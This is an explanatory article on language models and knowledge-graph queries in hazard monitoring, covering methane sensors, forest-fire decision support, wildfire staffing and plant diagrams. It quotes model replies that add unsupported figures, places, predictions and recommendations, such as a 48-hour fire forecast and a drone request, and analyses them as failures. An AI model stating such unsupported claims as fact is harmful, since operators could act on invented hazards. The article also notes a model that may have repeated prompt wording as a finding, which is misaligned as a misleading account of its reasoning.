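# Language models and knowledge graph queries in hazard monitoring: when retrieval-augmented answers go beyond the data

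## How a database query and a language model answer the same question

Hazard monitoring is the continuous watching of places and machines for signs of danger, such as gas in a mine, smoke over a forest, a rising river or a worn bearing. Sensors and inspectors produce records, which operators often have to search quickly for answers. An operator can query a database in a formal language and get back the matching entries, or ask a large language model in ordinary words. A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first fetches records and includes them in that text. Asking a model is much easier than writing a query, but its answer can include information that isn't in any record.

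In an invented example, a mine has four methane sensors. S1 reads 0.4% methane, S2 reads 1.3%, S3 reads 0.9%, and S4 has sent nothing since 06:10. The operator wants to know which sensors read above 1.0%.

### The question as a query

A knowledge graph holds facts as entities joined by named relations. In the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard format for such graphs, each fact is a triple of subject, predicate and object. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), from the consortium that maintains the web's standards, gives examples such as "Bob is a friend of Alice". Triples form a graph because the object of one can be the subject of another. The mine's graph might look like this:

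```
:S1  a :MethaneSensor ;  :methanePercent  0.4 .
:S2  a :MethaneSensor ;  :methanePercent  1.3 .
:S3  a :MethaneSensor ;  :methanePercent  0.9 .
:S4  a :MethaneSensor ;  :lastSignal      "06:10" .
```

The letter "a" means "is a", and the semicolon means that the next statement has the same subject, so each line holds two triples. The terms `MethaneSensor` and `methanePercent` come from the graph's ontology, the formal vocabulary that lists its classes, relations and the rules for combining them. The rules could specify that only a sensor has a `methanePercent` and that the value is a number.

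SPARQL is the standard query language for RDF. The operator's question becomes:

```
SELECT ?sensor
WHERE {
  ?sensor :methanePercent ?value .
  FILTER (?value > 1.0)
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables. The database finds the three triples with the predicate `methanePercent` and keeps those with a value above 1.0. The result is a table with one row, S2. Running the query again on the same data gives the same row.

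### The same question put to a model

Suppose a system puts the readings in a model's prompt and the model replies: "S2 is above 1.0%, at 1.3% and rising. S3 will pass the limit within two hours. Evacuate the east gallery."

The reply correctly states that S2 is at 1.3%, but nothing supports the rest of it. One reading per sensor cannot show a trend, and the graph does not record where any sensor hangs. Such additions are overreach, and this reply contains all five kinds.

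| Kind of overreach | What the answer adds without support | In the methane answer |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | A number, date or duration | "two hours" |
| Entity | A place, device, person or other named thing | "the east gallery" |
| Status | A present condition | "rising" |
| Prediction | A future event | "S3 will pass the limit" |
| Recommendation | An action to take | "evacuate" |

An answer overreaches when it adds a statement that the retrieved data do not support, even if the statement is true. S2 may well hang in the east gallery, for example, but the retrieved data do not include its location. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 model replies in which people marked the unsupported passages, likewise counts a statement as a hallucination if the reference text does not mention it, even when it might be true. One of its examples is a reply claiming,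 without any basis, that a restaurant takes credit cards. An answer may still include calculations that follow from the data, such as "S2 is 0.3 percentage points over". Rounding is usually harmless too, and the annotation guidelines in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) accept 11°C for a recorded 10.71°C. Rounding needs more care near a threshold, since 0.96% is below a limit of 1.0% but rounds to it.

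Annotators often sort errors by how they relate to the data. For example, the guidelines in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) separate facts that contradict the data from facts that can't be checked against it. The five kinds in the table are instead based on what an operator does with the sentence. A wrong figure misinforms the operator, while an unsupported recommendation can lead them to evacuate a tunnel or keep people in it.

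### Why models add material

Part of the explanation lies in how a model produces text. Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues (2023), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?*, give the standard formula for the probability of a text x made of N tokens (words or pieces of words):

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

In a language model, the probability of each token depends on the preceding text, including any retrieved records, and on what the model learned in training. These probabilities don't show whether a word comes from a record or from general knowledge. Text about methane often goes on to mention rising levels and evacuation, so a model may add them to its answer even when the records don't include them.

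A language model's general knowledge is a poor substitute for a missing record. In *GenSPARQL*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one graph of World Cup footballers without their playing positions and another of Nobel laureates without their birth years, then had three language models supply the missing values. The models got 69–90% of the birth years right but only 55–59% of the positions, where answering "midfielder" every time would have scored 33%. The models could draw on training text about these famous people, but no training text contains this morning's reading from S4.

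Developers also train models on people's judgements of which replies are helpful, and a reply that explains and warns can easily look more helpful than one that only names a sensor. Prompts can also encourage such replies. If a prompt tells the model to act as a safety adviser, "evacuate the east gallery" follows that instruction, but it still goes beyond the data if the retrieved data contains no evacuation rule and doesn't mention the gallery.

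How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Niu and colleagues had six models write overviews of businesses from structured records and customer reviews. Overall, 68.6% of the overviews contained unsupported or contradictory material, compared with 29.1% of the answers to questions about text passages. The rate for overviews ranged from about 26% for GPT-3.5 to 95% for one version of Llama 2. Those models date from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. Invented additions were much more common than contradictions of the source, and that pattern is more likely to hold for newer models.

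### Four designs

The systems operators use differ mainly in which component does each piece of work. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies designs partly on this basis, separating what the model infers from what outside software computes. For the methane question, the important difference is which component compares each reading with 1.0.

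In a system that uses only rules and queries, the database answers the question. An engineer writes the queries in advance, or an operator who knows SPARQL writes one on the spot. A rule engine starts from the stored triples, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions hold, and repeats until a pass adds nothing new. If S2 is the only sensor above 1.0%, the rule "a sensor above 1.0% is in alarm" adds one triple, which records that S2 is in alarm. The output can contain only stored facts and facts derived by the rules. A rule may be bad, but it is written down, so people can inspect it.

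Vector search works on passages of text, such as shift logs and manuals. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passages with similar topics and wording get vectors that point in similar directions. The system does the same with the question and ranks the passages by a similarity score, commonly the cosine of the angle between the vectors, q·d / (|q||d|). The top few passages go into the prompt, and the language model writes the answer. The search never compares 1.3 with 1.0. "S1 reads 0.4%" and "S2 reads 1.3%" are almost the same sentence, so their scores against the question will be close, and a system that keeps only two passages could choose S1 and S3 and leave out S2, the only sensor above 1.0%. Similarity is a loose standard in general. When Wu and colleagues used embeddings to match names to entities and lowered the required similarity from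 0.85 to 0.8, one of the new matches paired Australia with the USA.

A system can instead give the model part of the graph as text. KAPING, a method that Agrawal and colleagues describe, matches the entities named in a question to the graph and retrieves the triples around them. The system then adds those triples to the prompt, either unchanged or rewritten as sentences. This preserves the facts, and the line about S4's last signal may be among them. But the model makes the comparison itself, and its answer can go beyond the retrieved facts. Designers can try to prevent this through the prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to state every triple it receives, keep all numbers exactly and infer nothing. However, the software does not enforce such instructions.

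Text-to-query narrows the model's task to writing a SPARQL query from the question and, usually, some description of the ontology. The database runs the query and makes the comparison. *GRASP* (2025), a system of this type, includes in its task definition the option of concluding that no suitable query exists for the graph. If the system shows the result table unchanged, the answer stays within the stored facts. Many designs send the table back to a model to put into a sentence, and the model can again add "and rising" to a result of "S2, 1.3".

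### What the query leaves out

The query also fails, and its failure could sometimes be worse than the model's. It returned S2 but gave no sign that S4 exists. S4 has no `methanePercent` triple, so it never matched the pattern and never reached the filter. W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013) requires every variable in a basic graph pattern to have a value in every solution. One of its examples asks for names and e-mail addresses in data on three people, one of whom has an address but no recorded name. The result lists only the other two, with no warning.

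SPARQL has a remedy, the keyword `OPTIONAL`, which keeps an entry in the result even when part of the pattern finds nothing:

```
SELECT ?sensor ?value
WHERE {
  ?sensor a :MethaneSensor .
  OPTIONAL { ?sensor :methanePercent ?value }
  FILTER (!bound(?value) || ?value > 1.0)
}
```

This version returns S2 with 1.3 and S4 with a blank. It works only because the person who wrote it anticipated dead sensors. It would still miss the fault if the graph had kept S4's last value from before 06:10, because both queries would have treated that value as a current reading.

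An empty result is even harder to interpret. If S2 dropped to 0.8%, the original query would return no rows, and the mine would be below the threshold at every sensor that reports. The query would also return no rows if all four sensors lost power and their readings left the graph. Liu and colleagues list three explanations for an empty result: it may be the correct answer, the query may misrepresent the question, or the graph may lack the knowledge. In an example of missing knowledge from Wu and colleagues, a query for the positions of Argentina's players returns nothing because the graph has no positions for anyone. Knowledge can be missing from the graph even when somebody recorded the answer. In the biodiversity research data that *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026) describes, people could enter "none" for the species groups a publication had studied. The conversion to a graph turned "none"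 into the absence of a link, so it looked the same as an unanswered question.

*The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions* (2025) describes a system that treats every empty result as a failed query and tells the user that it cannot generate an accurate query. This is sensible for encyclopaedic questions, most of which have an answer. In a mine, however, a query for current hazards should return nothing when there are none, and the same policy would report that correct result as a failure.

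A fact that the graph neither states nor implies is unknown under the open-world assumption and false under the closed-world assumption. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) also tests a local version of the closed-world assumption, in which a missing fact counts as false only if someone has declared its relation complete. The mine needs this local version because the company installed the sensors and has a complete list of them, but its list of readings is incomplete.

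A language model that sees the line about S4 might well mention it, an advantage over the first query, but it is less certain to draw the right conclusion from the gap. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) asked three fairly small models about items missing from a list and varied only whether the list covered everything the question asked about. With a plain prompt, the models answered "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". Explaining the rule reduced these errors. But when the only hint that the list was partial was the type of source, no model recognised this more than 28% of the time under any of the four main prompts, including the one that explained the rule.

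Belardinelli and colleagues stated which relations were complete, and several of the six models they tested then made the opposite error, answering "unknown" where the prompt had declared the relation complete. They counted a scenario as solved only if the model got it right under all three assumptions. On the scenarios where the assumption changes the answer, scores ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Scout to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. So some models can do the task, at least when the prompt states what is complete, which an operator's prompt seldom does.

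Another weakness of text-to-query is that a translated query can run without error but answer the wrong question. Suppose the mine's graph also stored each sensor's highest reading of the day, and the model queried that instead of the current reading. The database would correctly return every sensor that had exceeded 1.0% at any time since midnight, and nothing in the list would show the operator the mistake.

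Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GGC*, measured how common such errors are for a small model they trained to write queries about films. About 90% of its queries returned the right answers. Of the 3,085 they classified as errors, 77.7% had the wrong meaning and 21.1% had faulty syntax. A system that relies on the database to report errors would therefore miss most of them, so some designers check a query before running it. Models can also rely on what they have memorised. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that a model, given a question about an imaginary graph, wrote a query using identifiers from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph.

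Sometimes the graph cannot express the question. In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) queried Wikidata for the fastest runner in the first semi-final of the men's 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics. The query returned Usain Bolt, who won the final, instead of the correct answer, Justin Gatlin, because Wikidata records that a runner reached a semi-final but not which one.

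## A forest fire system whose language model added a 48-hour prediction

Chandra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Decision support system for forest fire management using Ontology with Big Data*, describe an early system for forest officers in which one part runs SPARQL queries on a knowledge graph and another retrieves text and passes it to a language model. The paper gives one answer from each part to the same question about hot, dry regions. The query returned three regions with their readings. The model's reply named none of the three, predicted high risk in a different region within 48 hours, and suggested drones for yet another.

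### Fire records, weather codes and rules

Most of the system's data comes from Montesinho natural park in north-east Portugal. In *A Data Mining Approach to Predict Forest Fires using Meteorological Data*, Cortez and Morais combined a fire inspector's log with readings from a weather station in the middle of the park to produce 517 entries from 2000 to 2003. Each entry holds the month and weekday, a cell in a 9×9 grid over the park, four fire weather codes, the temperature, humidity, wind and rain at the time of detection, and the area that burned. Every entry records a fire, including the nearly half (247) whose burned area is listed as zero because less than 100 square metres burned. The data therefore includes no days without fires and no forecasts.

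The codes belong to Canada's Fire Weather Index system, which turns weather readings into ratings of how dry the forest floor is and how a fire would behave. Higher values mean more danger. The definitions in Natural Resources Canada's *Canadian Forest Fire Weather Index (FWI) System* can each be summarized in a line, and Cortez and Morais add how far back in time weather affects each moisture code.

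| Code | What it rates | Weather it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Fine Fuel Moisture Code (FFMC) | How easily litter and other fine fuel catches fire | About 16 hours |
| Duff Moisture Code (DMC) | Dryness of the loose, decaying layer under the litter | About 12 days |
| Drought Code (DC) | Dryness of the deep, compact layers | About 52 days |
| Initial Spread Index (ISI) | How fast a fire would spread | The FFMC combined with wind |

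All four assume a pine forest, as Natural Resources Canada points out, so they are a rougher guide elsewhere. The first version of the fire system, which Chandra, Abhishek and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Sensor Network Ontology based Decision Support System for Forest Fire Management*, built on the same park's data, includes a formula that converts the FFMC into actual moisture:

moisture (%) = 147.2 × (101 − FFMC) / (59.5 + FFMC)

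At an FFMC of 75, fine fuel holds water equal to about 28% of its dry weight. At 92 it holds about 9%.

The 2022 version used the Semantic Sensor Network ontology, a W3C vocabulary for sensors and their observations, and 42 if-then rules that turn numbers into labels. An FFMC above 92 means "extremely easy" ignition, and an ISI above 8 means "fast" spread. A DMC above 40 means that mop-up, putting out what still smoulders after the flames are down, will be "difficult and extensive".

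Some of these rules are bad. Under one, a rain reading above 1 means the fire has stopped, and the authors explain that there is no chance of fire where it is raining. The park's own data contradicts this. Every entry in the public copy, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Forest Fires* (2008), is a fire, and the rain readings for the half hour before detection go up to 6.4. At least one real fire therefore breaks the rule, though anyone can look up the rule and correct it.

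The 2024 version added rules about staffing and equipment, drawn from fire manuals from several countries. The paper gives the total as 110 in one place and over 200 in another. For example, a high-risk zone gets one brigade per 5,000 hectares, and a fire in terrain with difficult access gets helicopters. These recommendations don't count as overreach, because each one follows from a recorded fact and a written rule. A few rules seem to be reversed. One recommends action to reduce ignition risk when that risk is 0.5 or lower, so a scenario with a risk of 0.9 would not trigger it.

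### From a reading to a reply

Apache Spark, software that spreads the processing of large data streams over many computers, takes the sensor readings in batches, applies the rules and attaches the labels. In the paper's example, it processes Drought Code values 20 at a time and reports the mop-up needs for each. A label that signals danger becomes an alert, which goes to the language model. The model is supposed to add precautions that suit the situation.

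The language model gets its data separately, through vector search. The system converts the fire data into text and embeds it with the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. FAISS, a search library from Facebook, then finds the two documents closest to the question, and a question-answering model writes a reply from them. As with the methane readings, the search never compares a region's temperature with the limit.

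The limit of two documents matters for questions whose answer is a list. If each region had its own document and three regions met the conditions, the model would receive at most two of the three documents. Its answer could be complete only if a document covered several regions.

### One question, two answers

The SPARQL query asked for forest areas with a temperature above 30 degrees and humidity below 30%. It returned Pine Valley (35 degrees, 25%), Oak Ridge (34 degrees, 20%) and Maple Hill (32 degrees, 29%). For the language model the authors wrote the request in SQL, the query language of ordinary relational databases, with the same two conditions. The reply breaks down into these claims:

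| Claim in the model's reply | Kind | Compared with the query result |
|---|---|---|
| There is a dry spell, with wind that adds to the danger | Status | The result has no rain or wind in it |
| South Forest is at 28 degrees and 32% humidity | Entity, figures | Absent, and these readings fail both conditions |
| South Forest will probably pass high-risk thresholds within 48 hours | Prediction, figure | No forecast, and the reply names no threshold |
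| North Forest shows "severe risk parameters" | Entity, status | Absent, and the reply gives no reading |
| North Forest should get fire watch alerts and more surveillance drones | Recommendation | No rule or reading behind it |

None of the five claims has any support in the query result. Between them they cover every kind of overreach in the methane example.

The model may not have invented everything, since Chandra and colleagues don't show what data it received. If one of its two documents listed South Forest at 28 degrees and 32%, the model copied the readings correctly but was wrong to give them in answer to a question about hotter and drier places. The 48-hour prediction is harder to explain from the data. The system's four kinds of sensor measure current rain, wind, humidity and temperature, so the prediction would need a forecast from another source, and Chandra and colleagues mention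 none.

The query did not return North Forest. If both routes drew on the same data, North Forest either missed at least one of the conditions (above 30 degrees and below 30% humidity) or lacked a reading, like sensor S4 in the mine. In both cases, the reply calls for urgent action in a place that the query gave no reason to worry about.

The reply's omissions may be worse than its additions. An officer who read only the model's answer would not learn that Pine Valley was at 35 degrees, and might send the drones somewhere else. A faithfulness score would not reflect this omission, because it covers only the claims an answer makes. A reply that correctly gave only South Forest's readings could score 100% and still be useless.

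The difference in query language wouldn't matter if a database had run both queries, because their conditions are the same. But the paper describes no SQL database. The language model is connected to the FAISS index, which stores vectors and cannot execute SQL. So the model presumably received the query as text and continued from there. This would explain a lot, though nothing in the paper confirms it.

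The query's side of the comparison also has a problem, because its temperatures of 35 degrees for Pine Valley and 34 for Oak Ridge cannot come from the Montesinho data. That data identifies places only by grid cell, and its highest temperature is 33.3 degrees. The authors either used other data or made up the example. If they made it up, it is weak evidence of how often the system went beyond its data, but it still shows what sort of reply they considered an improvement.

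Chandra and colleagues describe the results of the two systems as "nearly identical" and credit the model with "additional insights and suggestions". A charitable reading is that the model also listed the three regions and they printed only its additions. But they don't print such a list or count the queries on which the two systems agreed. Their comparison of query performance covers running times.

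They also write that the ontology then evaluates the model's suggestions against its records of locations, temperatures and sensor areas, and that this ensures the suggestions are relevant and accurate. This would be an important safeguard, but they give no procedure for it. They don't explain how software would turn a sentence about South Forest into a form that can be tested against a knowledge graph. They also don't report how many suggestions passed or failed, or whether the 48-hour prediction was evaluated.

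The reasoner in the 2022 version, a rule engine that also warns of contradictions, would not have caught the language model's additions. It followed the open-world assumption, which treats missing facts as unknown rather than false, so it would have accepted a statement about a region missing from the graph, or about the day after tomorrow, without a warning. Catching additions requires checking each claim for support, which some later answer-checking systems do automatically.

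### The named model could not have written the reply

Chandra and colleagues name their question-answering model as dynamic_tinybert, from Intel. It almost certainly did not write the answer about South Forest.

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* distinguishes extractive question answering, in which the model takes the answer from the given text, from abstractive question answering, in which it generates the answer. Dynamic_tinybert is extractive. *Dynamic-TinyBERT* (Guskin, Wasserblat and colleagues, 2021) describes training this small six-layer model on SQuAD 1.1, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles in which each answer is a stretch of the article. The model gives every token in a passage two scores, one for being the start of the answer and one for being the end. The sample code in the model's documentation, Intel's *Dynamic-TinyBERT* (2021), finds the highest-scoring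 start and the highest-scoring end and prints the text from one to the other. In the example, the passage includes a request to remember the number 123456, the question is what the number was, and the correct output is "123456".

A model like this can still make mistakes, such as copying the reading for the wrong region, and the sample code picks a start and an end for the answer even when the passage doesn't contain one. But it cannot compose a prediction, because every word of its output is already in the retrieved text. An officer could therefore find the sentence and see who wrote it. Being able to trace an answer this way is an advantage in a hazard system, and the authors had such a model available.

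The replies printed in the paper look nothing like extracted text. Unless the passage about South Forest and North Forest was already in a document, a model other than dynamic_tinybert wrote it. The code beside another reply calls `llm_chain` with no indication of which model it uses, so nobody can rerun the example or find out whether a 2026 model would make the same additions. Intel also warns that dynamic_tinybert is not meant to inform decisions central to human life, which on any ordinary reading include fire alerts.

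### What the tests measured

The researchers scored five of the model's replies against reference answers fixed in advance. Precision (P) was the share of a reply's information that was relevant, and recall (R) was the share of the relevant information that the reply captured. The F-measure, which combines them as 2PR/(P + R), was between 0.70 and 0.83. The researchers take this as a sign that the replies were accurate.

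The scores cannot show that. The authors do not publish a reference answer or explain how they decided that two pieces of information matched. If a reply contains ten points and seven match a ten-point reference, precision, recall and F-measure are all 0.7, whether the other three points are harmless details or an invented evacuation order. An unsupported recommendation also raises the scores if the reference contains it.

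Three of the five questions also describe the same scenario in slightly different words (moderately easy ignition, slow spread, rain and wind unknown), so there are fewer than five distinct tests. The F-measures for these three were 0.76, 0.75 and 0.83. Rewording alone changed the score by almost 0.09, compared with a range of 0.13 across all five questions.

One reply is printed at some length. In the question, ignition was extremely easy, spread was fast, and the "DMC Rules" were difficult and extensive. The reply opens with a situation in which "the fire potential is low but the area is vast and extensive". The low fire potential contradicts the question. The vast area looks like a misreading of the mop-up label, because the question omitted the word "mop-up" and "extensive" seemed to describe the land. The reply then recommends writing an incident action plan, setting up communication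 channels and assigning tasks. These measures are sensible at any fire and use none of the data. The F-measure for this question was 0.71. If that score belongs to the printed reply, a reply can get the level of danger backwards and still score about as well as the other replies.

The "unknown" values in these questions have a similar origin. In a second test, the authors gave the model full records from the park, one of which lists both a wind of 3.1 km/h and a wind speed of "unknown". The likely cause is a 2022 rule that labels wind only above 50. No entry in the Montesinho data exceeds 9.4 km/h, so the label is always blank. Rain of 0.0 became "unknown" in the same way, because the rain rule needs a reading above 1. The authors then wrote questions from the labels alone, so the questions given to the language model presented two known readings as missing.

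The second test asked whether each of five records should trigger a fire alarm. The model answered "True" all five times, and the authors report that the answers were accurate. A program that always printed "True" would have done equally well, because the authors show no case where the right answer was "False". Three of the five records come from a day with the same four codes, slow expected spread and only moderately easy ignition, and in two of those three the humidity was 70% or more. Those would have been good candidates for "False", but every record in the data is a real fire, so it isn't clear what "False" would have meant. The records also included the burned area, 54.29 hectares in one case, which nobody knows when an alarm has to go off.

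The rule labels are more accurate. The ignition, spread and DMC labels in all five records agree with the thresholds from 2022, so the part of the system that compares numbers with limits worked, at least in the cases the authors show.

### Why an officer might want the advice

The team added the language model because the rule-based version needed a lot of human intervention. Somebody had to read the labels and decide what to do about them. The team wants each alert to arrive with precautions, so that forest officers can send orders to ground teams at once. It consulted fire management documents from Australia, Canada and India to inform the advice.

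This argument has some merit. "Fast spread" doesn't tell an officer what to do, and a new officer at two in the morning may well be glad of the right page from a manual. A strict filter also hides near misses. If South Forest's readings were real, it was within a couple of degrees and a couple of percentage points of the limits, and an officer would probably want to know that. A fire service also needs a forecast for the next 48 hours.

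But the system could have supplied most of this with its sources attached. A query with looser limits, say above 27 degrees and below 33%, would return South Forest as a near miss, along with the three regions that already meet the original limits. Cortez and Morais reproduce a diagram showing that the Canadian codes accept forecasts as well as observations. The system could have used a weather service's forecast to calculate the codes for the day after tomorrow, then applied its rules to label the result. An officer could trace and challenge that prediction, as they already can with the recommendations produced by the rules about brigades and helicopters. The printed reply, by contrast, gives a reading, a prediction and a request for drones in the same confident tone, without marking which parts come from the data.

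The authors themselves acknowledge that the system needs local knowledge wherever it is used. Advice from a manual written for another country's forests may not suit a park in Portugal, and an officer can judge that only if the reply cites the manual.

### When the recommendation is the question

*Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, October 2025) directly asks a language model to recommend how many people and how much money a wildfire needs that day. No database holds that answer, so the model has to go beyond the records. The researchers try to control what evidence it has when it does so.

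The model's evidence comes from a "geospatial awareness layer", ordinary software between the maps and the model. It takes a date and the coordinates of hotspots detected by satellites, groups hotspots within 3 km of each other, and draws an outline around each group. Then it runs SQL queries on a geographic database for everything relevant inside or near the outline: the three nearest fire stations, the number of residents, the vegetation and terrain, and the day's wind, temperature and fuel moisture. The database does the measuring and counting, and the layer puts the results into a short summary with fixed fields and units for the model to read.

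The layer handles gaps more carefully than the 2024 system did. When a geographic field has no value, the summary marks it "NA" instead of zero. The prompt also states that a day without hotspots does not mean the fire is out, because cloud or a late satellite pass can produce the same blank. The mine had the same problem with empty results, but here the instructions address it.

A second retrieval step looks for similar days in the history of other fires and lists the staffing and spending on each, which gives the model a reference for scale. The model then returns a fixed form with the two numbers, its reasons, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and six ratings, such as how hard the terrain is to work in. A validator checks the form's structure and units, and whether the values fall within set ranges. If a check fails, the system prompts the model again.

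Chen and colleagues used fourteen large California fires from 2020, nine as history and five as tests. They compared the model's daily numbers with the staffing and costs that incident commanders had reported. One baseline was a simple physical formula. It estimates flame length from a fire's heat and area, multiplies a flame-length class by the perimeter, and scales the result to staffing. Another was an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, trained on recent fire activity and weather. The table below gives the average errors for daily personnel, and the last column shows how many of the ten language models beat the physical formula.

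| Test fire | Physical formula | LSTM | Best language model | Models that beat the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CZU August Lightning | 3.22 | 5.54 | 2.28 (GPT-o3-mini) | 3 of 10 |
| El Dorado | 1.26 | 2.80 | 0.91 (GPT-5-mini) | 4 of 10 |
| LNU Lightning Complex | 4.50 | 6.84 | 1.23 (GPT-o3-mini) | 8 of 10 |
| SCU Lightning Complex | 1.90 | 3.36 | 1.08 (GPT-4o-mini) | 6 of 10 |
| August Complex | 2.70 | 4.32 | 2.52 (GPT-o3-mini) | 3 of 10 |

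On every fire, one of the language models had the lowest error for personnel, and one had the lowest error for daily cost. The authors conclude that models with the layer "consistently outperform" both baselines. That conclusion is too strong, because the best model differs from fire to fire and nobody could have known in advance which to trust. Across the fifty pairings of a model and a fire, the language models beat the physical formula 24 times on personnel and 33 times on cost. GPT-o3-mini does look good, with a lower personnel error than the formula on four of the five fires, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did worse than the formula on four.

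The errors also have no stated unit. An average error of 2.28 people is hardly possible when staffing runs into the hundreds, so the numbers are on some other scale. They can be used to rank the methods, but a commander can't tell from them how far wrong a recommendation might be.

The clearest evidence of the layer's effect comes from running the same model with and without it. On the SCU fire, GPT-5 without the layer recommended two to three times the actual staffing over five days in August because it used only the fire's heat and size. With the layer, it also factored in the small population nearby, and its recommendations were much closer to the actual staffing. On the CZU fire, GPT-5-mini without the layer estimated the cost at less than a quarter of the true figure on peak days. With the layer, it factored in dense evergreen forest and a growing number of residents at risk, and its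 estimates followed the real costs more closely. The authors chose both cases to illustrate the layer's benefit.

A broader comparison is less favorable to the geographic data. The authors also tested a version that received the similar past days and a plain text summary but no geographic data, and they report that it consistently did worse than the full system. On CZU personnel, however, its error was 2.90, lower than that of seven of the ten models that had the geographic data in that comparison. They don't name the model used in the text-only version, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference comes from the data and how much from the model.

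The target was reported staffing, which is the number of people commanders sent. Several of these fires were burning at once in August 2020, so commanders may have sent fewer people than they needed. A model that matched the reports perfectly would repeat any such shortages. The paper describes the history fires and test fires as separate in time, but they burned during the same months, so the similar past days in the prompt could reflect the same shortages. The models were all released years after these fires, so they may also have learned something about them in training.

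Even so, an officer has far more to check this output against than with the drones for North Forest. If the model's reason is that few people live near the fire, the officer can compare it with the population figure in the summary. If the model recommends 800 people, the list of similar days shows how many other fires got. Reasons that don't correspond to any field in the summary are harder to check. On the CZU fire, GPT-o3-mini cut its recommendation from 650 people to 600 and gave crew fatigue as one reason. The summary contains the number of days since the fire started and the total days worked, but no report on the state of the crews. The phrase "crew fatigue" does appear in the prompt, which instructs the model to take it into account. Chen and colleagues treat the remark as a sign that the model was using the data well, but the model could equally have been repeating the prompt as if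 it were a finding. The validator would pass the remark either way, because it checks only form, units and ranges.

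## Plant diagrams: four ways of retrieving the same facts

A piping and instrumentation diagram shows a chemical plant's tanks, pumps, valves, pipes and instruments, how they connect, and which instrument controls which valve. It also gives specifications, such as a pipe's diameter or the pressure at which a safety valve opens (its set pressure). Engineers mostly trace these diagrams by hand, in PDFs.

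Mistakes in reading plant diagrams can be dangerous. Before a crew opens a tank, it has to close off every line that leads into it, and a valve missing from the list of those to close can leave a line live. An engineer who thinks a safety valve opens at a lower pressure than it really does may rely on protection that comes too late.

In *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*, Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026) built a chat system for questions about such a diagram and compared several ways of giving a language model the diagram's contents. Each method draws on the same facts and every question has a written reference answer, so the comparison is cleaner than the one between the two parts of the forest fire system.

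The test diagram is a one-page example from DEXPI, an industry standard for machine-readable diagrams. Pump P4711 sends fluid through heat exchanger H1007 into tank T4750, and pump P4712 draws it out. Some of the fluid returns to the tank through a second exchanger, H1008. A safety valve, SV 104.01, opens at 6.0 bar and also discharges into the tank. Software turns the file into a graph. Each item is a node with its own properties, and relations such as `send_to` connect the nodes.

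### Four routes to an answer

A direct conversion produces far too much detail. Alimin, Schulze Balhorn and colleagues (2025) got 212 nodes and 405 relationships from this one page in *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)*, an earlier paper from the same group. The 2026 system merges minor parts into larger ones and drops properties unrelated to the process, which cuts the text from about 66,000 tokens to about 7,000.

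**ContextRAG** gives the model the whole condensed graph. Software exports the graph as text, removes internal identifiers and other clutter, and puts the rest in the prompt. The model has to find the right node and read off the value.

**VectorRAG** searches for nodes by semantic similarity. In advance, GPT-4o writes two descriptions of every node, one of its role in the whole process and one of its links to its neighbours. The system embeds these descriptions and gives the model the descriptions of the few nodes that rank closest to the question. The retrieved data therefore includes text written by a model. GPT-4o's description of tank T4750 calls it "a critical storage and transfer point". An answer that repeated this would be faithful to the retrieved data, but the diagram doesn't record how critical a tank is.

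**PathRAG** imitates an engineer tracing a line. Vector search picks the starting nodes. At each node, a model decides whether it has enough information to answer the question. If not, it writes a description of what to look for next, and the system moves to the neighbour that matches best. For a question about controlling a stream's temperature, the search might start at a heat exchanger and go through the controller and actuator to the cooling-water valve. The tests allowed two starting points and a depth of three. Four fittings lie between tank T4750 and pump P4712, so a search could stop short of the pump unless the condensed graph merges some of them.

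**CypherRAG** is text-to-query. The model receives the question and the graph's schema, a list of its labels, relations and properties. It writes a query in Cypher, the language of the graph database Neo4j, and the database runs it. With simplified names, a query for the valves that feed the tank would look like this:

```
MATCH (v:Valve)-[:send_to]->(t:Tank {tag: "T4750"})
RETURN v.tag
```

A model then writes the final answer, so it can still add to what the database returned. This step is standard. LangChain makes the software the study uses, and its *Build a Question Answering application over a Graph Database* lists the same three stages of writing a query, running it and answering from the results. But designers can omit the last stage, and LangChain's *Neo4j Cypher graph QA* includes an option to return the database's result directly. Alimin and Schweidtmann keep the model-written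 answer, but their interface also shows what each tool retrieved, so an engineer can compare the two.

### Nineteen questions, two runs each

Ten of the 19 questions are about recorded facts. Eight of these require a single value, such as a pump's flow rate, and two require a full list, such as all the valves. Five others require tracing a path, three require what the authors call knowledge inference, and one requires a summary of the process. Each setup answered every question twice, with one call to one tool. GPT-5-mini compared each answer with the reference and scored it from 1 to 5 on relatedness, completeness, correctness and coherence. The study's "accuracy" is the average of these four scores, rescaled so that the maximum is 1.

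The table gives the scores when GPT-5-mini also wrote the answers. The last row is the average over eight commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Question type | Whole graph | Vector search | Path tracing | Cypher query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact (8) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| List (2) | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Path (5) | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
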